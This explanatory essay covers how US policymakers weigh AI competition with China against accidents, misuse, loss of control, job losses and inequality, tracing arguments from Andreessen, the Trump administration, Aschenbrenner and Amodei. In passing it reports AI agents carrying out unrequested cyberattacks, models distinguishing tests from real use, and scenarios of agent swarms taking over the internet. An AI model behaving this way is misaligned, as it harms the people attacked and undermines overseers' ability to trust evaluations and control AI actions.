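# How AI competition between states is weighed against other AI risks in policy

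## The risks being ranked and how rivalry with China entered AI policy

AI competition between states is the contest among governments, and among the companies in their countries, to get ahead in building and using artificial intelligence. Policymakers have to decide how much weight to give this contest relative to AI's other risks, such as accidents, misuse, loss of human control, job losses and wider inequality. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. Developers in those two countries built nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues with more than 100 expert contributors.

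"AI leadership" means being ahead of other states in AI, but the phrase means little unless the speaker specifies in what. A country may have the best models, the most computing power, the widest use of AI across its economy, the armed forces that use it best or the largest share of world markets, and it can lead in one of these without leading in the others. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers need compute to train and run them, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, and building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments can restrict a rival's compute through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to another country.

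A country that is behind has some ways around this. Its developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation, or they can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Countries also compete to sell the technology stack abroad, which consists of chips, networks, cloud services, models and applications. China's Digital Silk Road, its programme of building digital infrastructure in other countries, is part of that competition.

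### The four concerns

The modest fear about a rival leading in AI is that it will earn more, fight better and set technical standards that others must follow. The extreme fear is that it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning behind the extreme fear. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up, and whichever country gets there first, even by a little, pulls further ahead. It uses its better AI to build weapons, hacking tools and automated factories. Eventually it can disable its rivals' defences and shut down their AI programmes with little loss to itself. Each step is a forecast that could be wrong on its own, and the whole argument depends on the winners being able to control what they have built.

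Safety covers accidents, such as an AI system writing faulty code for a hospital; misuse, where people use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development; and loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence that a model is safe.

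The labour concern is that AI will do work people now earn a living from. Around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, include tasks that AI can perform or help with. These figures measure exposure to AI, not expected job losses. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, while others found that fewer young people were getting work in the most exposed occupations.

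Inequality is a separate worry, because a country could keep everybody employed and still see income shift from wages to the owners of AI companies. AI could also widen inequality between countries. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's boost to growth is more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. A government in a poor country may see an American lead and a Chinese lead as much the same problem.

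People who rank these concerns differently often hold different forecasts. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into a dominance doctrine (the first country to build superhuman AI rules the rest), an extinction doctrine (humanity loses control of it) and a replacement doctrine (AI takes over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation). Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance. They disagree about whether anyone could control the result, and if nobody could, it hardly matters which country built it. Amadori and colleagues concede that the categories overlap and that many experts give some weight to more than one.

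### What it means for one risk to outrank another

Someone who says that losing the lead to China outranks the other risks might mean any of three things, and each leads to different policies.

The most demanding way to rank a concern is to give it absolute priority, so that it overrides all others whenever it is at stake, however slightly. Few people would explicitly defend this, but some rules come close. In the chip controls of October 2022, American officials required a licence for supplying Chinese factories that make chips beyond a set technical level. If the factory's owner is Chinese, the application faces a "presumption of denial", according to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports. Officials therefore start from refusal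 even when an order is small or looks harmless.

Greater weight is a looser idea, meaning that a concern counts for more when it conflicts with another but can still be outweighed. Under the same chip rules, for example, officials decide case by case when a multinational company owns the factory. They can give security more weight and still approve a sale that carries little risk and matters a great deal to an allied country's firm.

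Treating a risk as the greatest is different from giving it absolute priority, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials put the harm of losing the lead at 100 and the harm of a major AI accident at 60. A proposed testing rule would raise the chance of losing the lead by half a percentage point and cut the chance of an accident by two points. The rule would add 0.5 to the expected harm from losing the lead and take 1.2 off the expected harm from an accident, so officials who weigh the two would adopt it, even though losing the lead is their bigger concern. Officials who gave absolute priority to keeping the lead would reject it, because it makes losing the lead more likely. To judge a particular rule, officials therefore need to know how much it would change each risk, not just which risk is greatest.

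The claim may also be only that this problem needs to be dealt with earlier than others. A government might secure its AI laboratories against spies this year and delay a large retraining programme until it can see which occupations are shrinking, even if it believes that job losses will end up doing more harm. Spies can do irreversible damage next week, whereas evidence about employment arrives slowly and retraining the wrong people wastes money.

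### Where the concerns conflict

Mandatory testing is the standard example of conflict between safety rules and competition. If a regulator requires three months of safety tests before a company may release a frontier model, the company loses three months of sales, and a foreign competitor with no such rule has three months to catch up. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off for firms and then for countries, where it is strongest if a government believes that others are not taking comparable measures. How much a country's lead suffers depends on whether leadership means market share or the quality of its best models. A rule that delays release need not delay research, since leading companies already keep more capable systems in-house than they sell. Such a rule would therefore threaten market share before model quality.

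Guarding a model's weights against theft serves both competition with China and safety. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. A rival state that stole the weights of an American frontier model would get the model for far less than its developer spent on it, so guarding them protects the American lead. Guarding them also reduces safety risks, because a stolen copy has the drawbacks that Bengio and colleagues list for open-weight models: nobody can recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and it can run unmonitored. A government can therefore pay for that protection without first deciding whether it fears China or rogue AI more.

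Labour policy conflicts only partly with AI competition between states. The applications that raise productivity are often the ones that displace workers, so a state that wants to lead in the use of AI across its economy will bring on the disruption sooner. Slowing deployment to give workers time would mean giving up some of that leadership. It would weaken the state's position in military AI much less, because few of the affected jobs are there.

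### From China's 2017 plan to January 2025

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China was to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, ahead in some technologies by 2025, and the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion renminbi. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the planners called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". They also expected AI to change the structure of employment and threaten privacy, asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, and admitted that China lacked high-end chips.

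American readers mostly noticed the date 2030. Then came race framing, which describes AI policy as a contest between states that one of them will win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, traces the early commercial uses of this framing. When the Senate called in Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had harvested Facebook users' data, he told senators that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The argument that regulation helps China was therefore in use well before ChatGPT, in a dispute about privacy.

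The government's own version came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics. Its leaders, former Google head Eric Schmidt and former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They judged China a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to pass the United States within a decade. They also saw the contest as one of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. They wanted $40 billion for federal AI research. They also wanted perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip-making, because a single plant 110 miles from China made most of the world's most advanced chips.

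Schmidt and Work also expected criminals and terrorists to use AI, and they worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs. Part of the research money was meant to spread access more widely. But the reason they gave for urgency was winning against China.

American policy changed eighteen months later. The United States had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped that "sliding scale" and said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. This change affects how risks are ranked. A government that wants the largest possible lead can never reach its target and turn to something else, as it could when the target was two generations, and it will count any measure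 that narrows the gap as a loss.

Three weeks after the speech, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, items for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. It also limited the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the restrictions by citing China's weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance of its own citizens, and one official pointed to the 2030 goal from the 2017 plan.

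Some observers see a further motive. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that in 2021 and 2022 Washington's concern shifted from the misuse of advanced AI by anyone to China, and that officials feared China might be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. The Commerce Department's announcement doesn't mention AGI, so the claim rests on what people close to the policy believed. Some of them were certainly thinking about such things. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, names Jason Matheny among those behind the controls. Matheny had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and later worked at the commission. Some of the people worried about catastrophe were also worried about China.

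In Congress, the rivalry became an argument about domestic rules. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. Leach found that participants used shared stories about AI to promote some forms of regulation and to dismiss others as unworkable or even anti-American. The clearest example came from California in 2024, when legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "deregulation sacrifice" for the wider pattern, in which politicians of both parties came to accept only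 regulation that would not hamper the country against China.

Whether, and how far, China was racing is disputed. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that people associated with the United States built and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this conclusion with approval and warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-authored the research behind Transformer's history, so his view and that history should not count as independent evidence. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed think tanks that appear in its account. China's 2017 plan only partly fits their view. Chinese planners did announce a competition, in their own words and with dates, but the goals they listed were industries, applications and scientific standing.

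In his farewell address on January 15, 2025, Biden warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that in private his senior officials "basically said" that "nothing else matters" besides keeping China from getting there first. They had also talked to its reporters about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every background conversation came back to competition with China.

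Taken literally, that sentence gives the lead absolute priority, but the evidence better fits a view that gives it greater weight than other risks, perhaps much greater. The sentence paraphrases unnamed officials, and its meaning depends heavily on the word "basically". In the same column Sullivan, on the record, listed lethal weapons in many hands, mass disruption of jobs and an avalanche of misinformation among the things that could go wrong, and said that Donald Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. Someone who cared only about the lead would be unlikely to propose negotiating rules with the rival.

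Sullivan also recalled a conversation with Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who had called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Andreessen told him that a national security adviser should think about more than downside risk, and should care whether the world's AI applications ran "on American rails" or another country's. Sullivan thought this was a very fair point.

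## The case that a rival's AI leadership is the greatest risk

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the best-known argument for ranking a Chinese lead above every other AI risk. Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published the essay on 6 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Most of the essay's nearly 7,000 words concern other risks. The few paragraphs on China come near the end, and they support his ranking only if he has already dealt with those other risks.

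### The five risks he sets aside

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI has no goals because it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, whereas evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete. He adds that the fear is unscientific because the people who hold it can't say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near.

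The point about goals doesn't cover much of what researchers mean by loss of control. A system that pursues a badly specified task can do unintended damage and get around attempts to stop it without being alive. The complaint about testability was fairer in 2023 than it is now. Researchers have since built tests for the relevant abilities, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 which of those abilities were improving.

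Andreessen doesn't really deny that AI could harm society through hate speech and misinformation, and he grants that every country bans some content. But he worries that any system for restricting what AI produces will grow until governments and activists use it to suppress opinions they dislike, as he thinks happened with social media. He is objecting to one remedy, which leaves open how much damage the misinformation does.

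His answer on jobs is the standard one from economics textbooks. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers at higher wages because each worker now produces more. In his view, people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume that there is a fixed amount of work, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. He points out that in late 2019, after two decades of panic about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He adds that even if AI replaced all existing human labour, prices would fall to almost nothing and demand would soar. This last argument is the weakest, because cheap goods don't provide an income to somebody whose work no employer needs. Employment data will have to show whether AI puts people in that position.

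Andreessen also says AI won't lead to inequality, because a technology's owner makes the most money by selling it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the profits to build cheaper models. He says customers end up with most of the value. But he also mentions that Elon Musk became the richest man in the world this way, so the example shows that a product can spread widely while its ownership stays concentrated.

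He accepts only the fifth risk, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks banning AI would be hopeless because it is "like air" and anyone can learn to build it from free courses. He would rely on existing criminal law and use AI to defend against hackers, biological attacks and terrorists.

### From China's aims to a policy of speed

Andreessen then turns to China. With one step filled in that he leaves unstated (the fourth), his argument runs:

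1. Each of the five other risks is either unfounded or manageable with existing laws and defensive technology.
2. China's government sees AI as a means of controlling its population.
3. It intends to spread that use abroad, through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok.
4. If China leads the world in AI, it will succeed in this. If the West leads, it won't.
5. A Chinese lead is therefore the greatest risk of AI.
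6. The West will stay ahead only if its companies build and deploy AI as fast as they can.
7. Governments should therefore let them.

He wants big companies and start-ups to build AI without restraint, and he opposes rules that would protect the big companies from competitors. He argues that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He also wants governments to help companies develop defensive uses of AI and to put their full power behind Western dominance of the technology, "including ultimately inside China itself". His slogan, "We win, they lose," comes from Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy.

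If Andreessen is wrong that AI cannot escape human control, he needs to compare a world under Chinese influence with one in which nobody controls the most capable systems, which he never does. This possibility weakens his case for speed more than his ranking of the risks, because building as fast as possible leaves less time to find faults, and a Western company's uncontrolled AI would be no safer than a Chinese one's. If he is wrong only about jobs or inequality, a Chinese lead could still be the greatest risk, but driving AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can" would cause harms that he assumes do not exist.

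He goes too far in saying that China's leaders see AI as a tool of population control, "full stop". The State Council's 2017 plan, which is among the sources he links, gives less prominence to social stability than to industry and science. The weaker claim that population control is one important Chinese use of AI is much easier to defend, and it is enough to support the rest of his argument.

The claim about China spreading that use abroad matters more to the argument. If foreign governments buy Chinese equipment without adopting Chinese methods, the harm falls mainly on people in China, and an American lead in AI would do little to help them. Andreessen names networks, loans and apps as the channels but offers hardly any evidence that they change how the buyers govern.

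Andreessen also assumes that somebody wins. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the interviewer doubts that anyone could be said to have won the electricity race. Many countries had electricity, and each put it to its own uses. It still shifted power between them, so the comparison doesn't make a lead harmless. Andreessen's own remarks on misuse raise the same doubt about a winner. If AI is like air, and open-source models should spread without limit, then Chinese developers will have them too, and it is hard to see how either side could keep the other from having good AI. "Dominance" would have to mean something narrower, such as the largest market share.

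A person can also believe everything Andreessen says about China and still reject his policy. Export controls, better-guarded laboratories and public research money could all protect a lead while companies went through safety tests. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs similarly says he would thwart China's plans too, but asks why doing so has to make Andreessen and people like him richer.

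### The White House version

Later versions of the argument depend less on what China's leaders want. The central claim of America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, is that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, quotes this line to support its own call for the United States to prevail in "the defining competition of the 21st century".

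The reasoning is that an early lead in market share can reinforce itself. Programmers write software for the chips and models that most customers already use. New customers then choose those chips and models because the software exists, and the supplier earns the money to develop the next generation. This can happen whichever country leads and whatever its government thinks about surveillance.

The administration sought global dominance, a broader goal than keeping China from getting ahead. It wanted fewer federal rules, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and exports of complete American technology stacks to friendly countries. It also wanted to deny advanced compute to adversaries and press allies to do the same. The plan addressed other risks too, through research on understanding and controlling AI systems, testing of frontier models for national security dangers, and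 a programme to study AI's effects on workers.

David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, proposed judging American success by whether the world runs on American technology. The Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) similarly argues that the American lead depends on whether other countries keep building on American technology or move to an alternative stack. Anyone can measure market share, but a high share would not establish influence, because a country can run its hospitals on American chips and still vote against the United States at the UN. Judging success this way also favours selling chips as widely as possible, which conflicts with denying them to adversaries, as in the case of sales to China.

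Sacks also made a military argument. He said on his podcast in mid-2025 that the armies of the future would be drones and robots run by AI. Axios, reporting this, described one of the few beliefs Trump and Biden shared, that America must either keep its advantage or live in a world dominated by communist China. Members of Congress and people who advise them make similar arguments. At a hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Representative John Moolenaar called a "decisive lead" essential, and Dmitri Alperovitch, founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said AI will transform "every industry, every battlefield, and every government". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the risk most directly in June 2026, when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks' website, *US is 'superhero',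 China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

People can hold this view and still take accidents and unemployment seriously. A country that keeps its power can compensate workers or fix faulty systems later, whereas one that loses its power to a rival may never get it back. This argument seems better than Andreessen's because it doesn't depend on his being right about all five other risks. But it does depend on a lost lead being close to permanent, which is plausible for a decisive strategic advantage and much less so for market share, which companies often lose and regain. It also depends on the other harms being reversible, and loss of control might not be.

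### Overriding state laws

At home, the administration has used the argument mainly against state governments. Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written many of the rules. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass such a ban, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

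Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that AI leadership will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". Its specific complaints about state laws, in the Federal Register (2025) text, are that differing rules are hard for start-ups to comply with, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. These are domestic complaints, and they bear on competition with China only if the burdens slow American developers enough to affect the lead.

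Under the order, the attorney general had to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. But a president can't repeal a state law, and neither can the federal measures that followed. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted at the end of November that none of these measures was a statute. State AI laws remain in force unless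 a court blocks them or a legislature changes them.

Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which is based on giving people notice, in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025, before Trump's order, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for the change. In California, a district court refused xAI's request to block a law that makes companies disclose what is in their training data. The state has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

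Only Congress could settle the matter by statute. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The following month they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

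Overriding state law in this way is different from deregulation. Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would let the federal government restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill could appeal to people worried about China, because one national rulebook costs developers less than fifty state ones, and also to people worried about accidents, because most states have no comparable power.

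The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and hasn't become law. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. That improves the chances of floor preemption, which would give companies much less of the uniformity that Trump promised them.

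### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for developers to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, for democratic governments to share common safety standards, and for negotiations with China. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk indicated that he agreed.

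Trump answered the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but named none. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Over the following days he called the companies' concerns a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

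Like Andreessen in his essay, Trump first dismisses the other risks and then ranks China on top, so the ranking needs a new defence if the dismissal is wrong. The slogan doesn't specify what winning means or why the winner would take everything. In July he had been more tentative, saying "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to Asia Times (2026).

Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" also addresses only part of what Amodei proposed. China would gain on American companies if they slowed down alone, but not necessarily if it slowed down too, and Trump himself was expecting to discuss AI with Xi Jinping at the White House later that month. His reply leaves open the serious question of whether China would keep to such a deal.

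The administration's actions in 2026 were less one-sided than Trump's statements. In June he signed an order that let companies choose whether to submit new models for government review. That same month, according to Garekar, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Officials relied on export control law because they had no AI safety law to use. The administration seems to have given the AI lead very great weight but not absolute priority, since it held back two of the country's most advanced models over a specific security threat.

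Congressional leaders were closer than the slogan suggests. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted "some guardrails" without giving up the country's edge over China, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to slow AI development. Neither offered concrete steps.

### Who gains from the argument

Critics often object that the people who make this argument stand to profit from it. Jacobs complains that Andreessen questions the motives of AI's critics but never examines his own, although he profits from AI's success. The newsletter Disconnect treats his essay as a successor to his firm's promotion of cryptocurrency.

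There is good evidence that companies use the China argument to get things they want anyway. Andreessen Horowitz invoked China against SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed testing duties on the kind of developers it invests in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument worked.

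OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the Action Plan is a clearer case. The company asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. It also wanted to keep the right to train on copyrighted material, and warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The New York Times and several authors were suing it for copyright infringement at the time. OpenAI also urged the government to adopt AI faster, and in June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. It had a financial interest in nearly everything it recommended on national security grounds, though the timing doesn't prove that the argument won the contract.

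Companies have cited competition with China to argue against privacy rules, safety tests and copyright claims, so officials have reason to ask each time what kind of lead the rule would affect, and by how much.

The claim about China can be true even if companies profit from making it. People with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions, including the Biden officials who imposed the chip controls against the industry's commercial interests. Andreessen accepts the same principle when he discusses supporters of AI regulation. He divides them into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules, but concedes that attacking their motives "isn't sufficient" and that their arguments need answering on the merits.

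Each side also questions the other's motives. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals, and of fearing lawsuits if Anthropic's products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks and Trump can't both be right about what regulation would do to Anthropic. If self-interest can explain both a company's opposition to rules one year and its support for them the next, it is a poor guide to whether the rules are good.

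Officials have more reason to consider a developer's interests when they can't check its figures. A developer knows much more than its regulator about what three months of mandatory testing would cost, and it gains from a high estimate, so officials should discount its estimate. They don't need to take its word on how American and Chinese models compare, because anyone with access to both can test them on the same problems.

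## The case for keeping a lead in order to afford caution

Some people accept much of the case against a Chinese lead in AI and still want developers to slow down. They think democracies should stay well ahead of China, mainly by denying it advanced chips, and should use part of that lead to make their own systems safe. A developer two years ahead of its rival can take six months to investigate a model that behaves strangely and still be in front, while a developer only two months ahead can hardly stop to do so.

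### From *Situational Awareness* to the entente strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI systems might well do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that the resulting speed-up in research would give the leading country superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a decisive strategic advantage. He considered controlling such systems a solvable engineering problem, but one that people could easily get wrong in a hurry. He argued that if the United States had a two-year lead, it could give up some of that lead when researchers needed time.

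He therefore wanted AI companies to guard their weights and research secrets much better against Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take charge of the work before long. He also proposed offering China a share of AI's peaceful benefits in return for limits, but only once the United States was clearly going to win.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a related plan, which he called an "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, so that fewer and fewer countries had a reason to stay outside. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage might be enough.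 The plan was mainly meant to help democracies prevail and had little to do with developing AI slowly.

Caution played a larger part in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January. Amodei wanted limited rules until stronger evidence of imminent danger appeared. As Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he also thought it basically impossible to stop or slow AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. But he allowed for a slight moderation, because democracies could hold autocracies back for a few years by withholding chips and use the time to build AI more carefully.

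Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capabilities. To do so, they would have to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models and from using restricted chips, whether smuggled or in rented data centres abroad. Anthropic wanted this lead for safety as well as military reasons, because it thought a close race discourages companies from testing their models and governments from requiring tests. It also expected safety talks with China to go best if America had a large advantage.

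A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, based on aircraft regulation. He also restated the coalition plan, under which members would share chips freely with each other and deny them to adversaries.

### Three steps for slowing down

In September Amodei decided that testing and transparency were not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

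He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one. The models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's first step is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Without them, a company that slowed down would have trouble proving it to competitors. He suggests METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without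 waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law. Leicht and Singer (2026) add in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has not settled what to limit. The limits could apply to a model's abilities, the compute a company uses for research, or how the company divides its resources between new models and existing ones.

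Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei would keep pressure on China while they tried. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. He doesn't insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

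His view changed less than it first seems. In January he already thought democracies could use a lead to be more cautious. By September he thought they needed to start doing so, and to moderate their pace more than slightly.

### A proposed law and a delayed model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would make much of this compulsory. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first.

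The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the details. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, since a model can go wrong or be stolen before anyone sells it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models and could block a training run as well as a release. The law would also require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. To control the pace of frontier development, an agency would hold back models whose abilities passed set thresholds without matching safety and security. Parekh calls the combined powers "something close to a license to train". Amodei had earlier considered capping the compute used for research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

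Anthropic also chose on its own to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its model weights and improve its alignment work, which aims to make models act as people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

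OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman also called for shared limits, but according to Parekh they proposed no enforcement and no role for government. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the legislative outline has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

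### How long a lead is needed, and who spends it

Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, but he also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, a limit that Bauschard (2026) discusses in *The Race to What?*. In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's. A lead of several months is too short for the slowdown Amodei wants, so the rest of the time would have to come from tighter chip controls or from China slowing down as well.

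Timing makes this harder, because on Amodei's forecasts the danger could come before the lead that is supposed to make dealing with it possible. Anthropic hopes for a lead in 2028, but the swarm attack that Amodei warned of in September 2026 might be only six to twelve months away.

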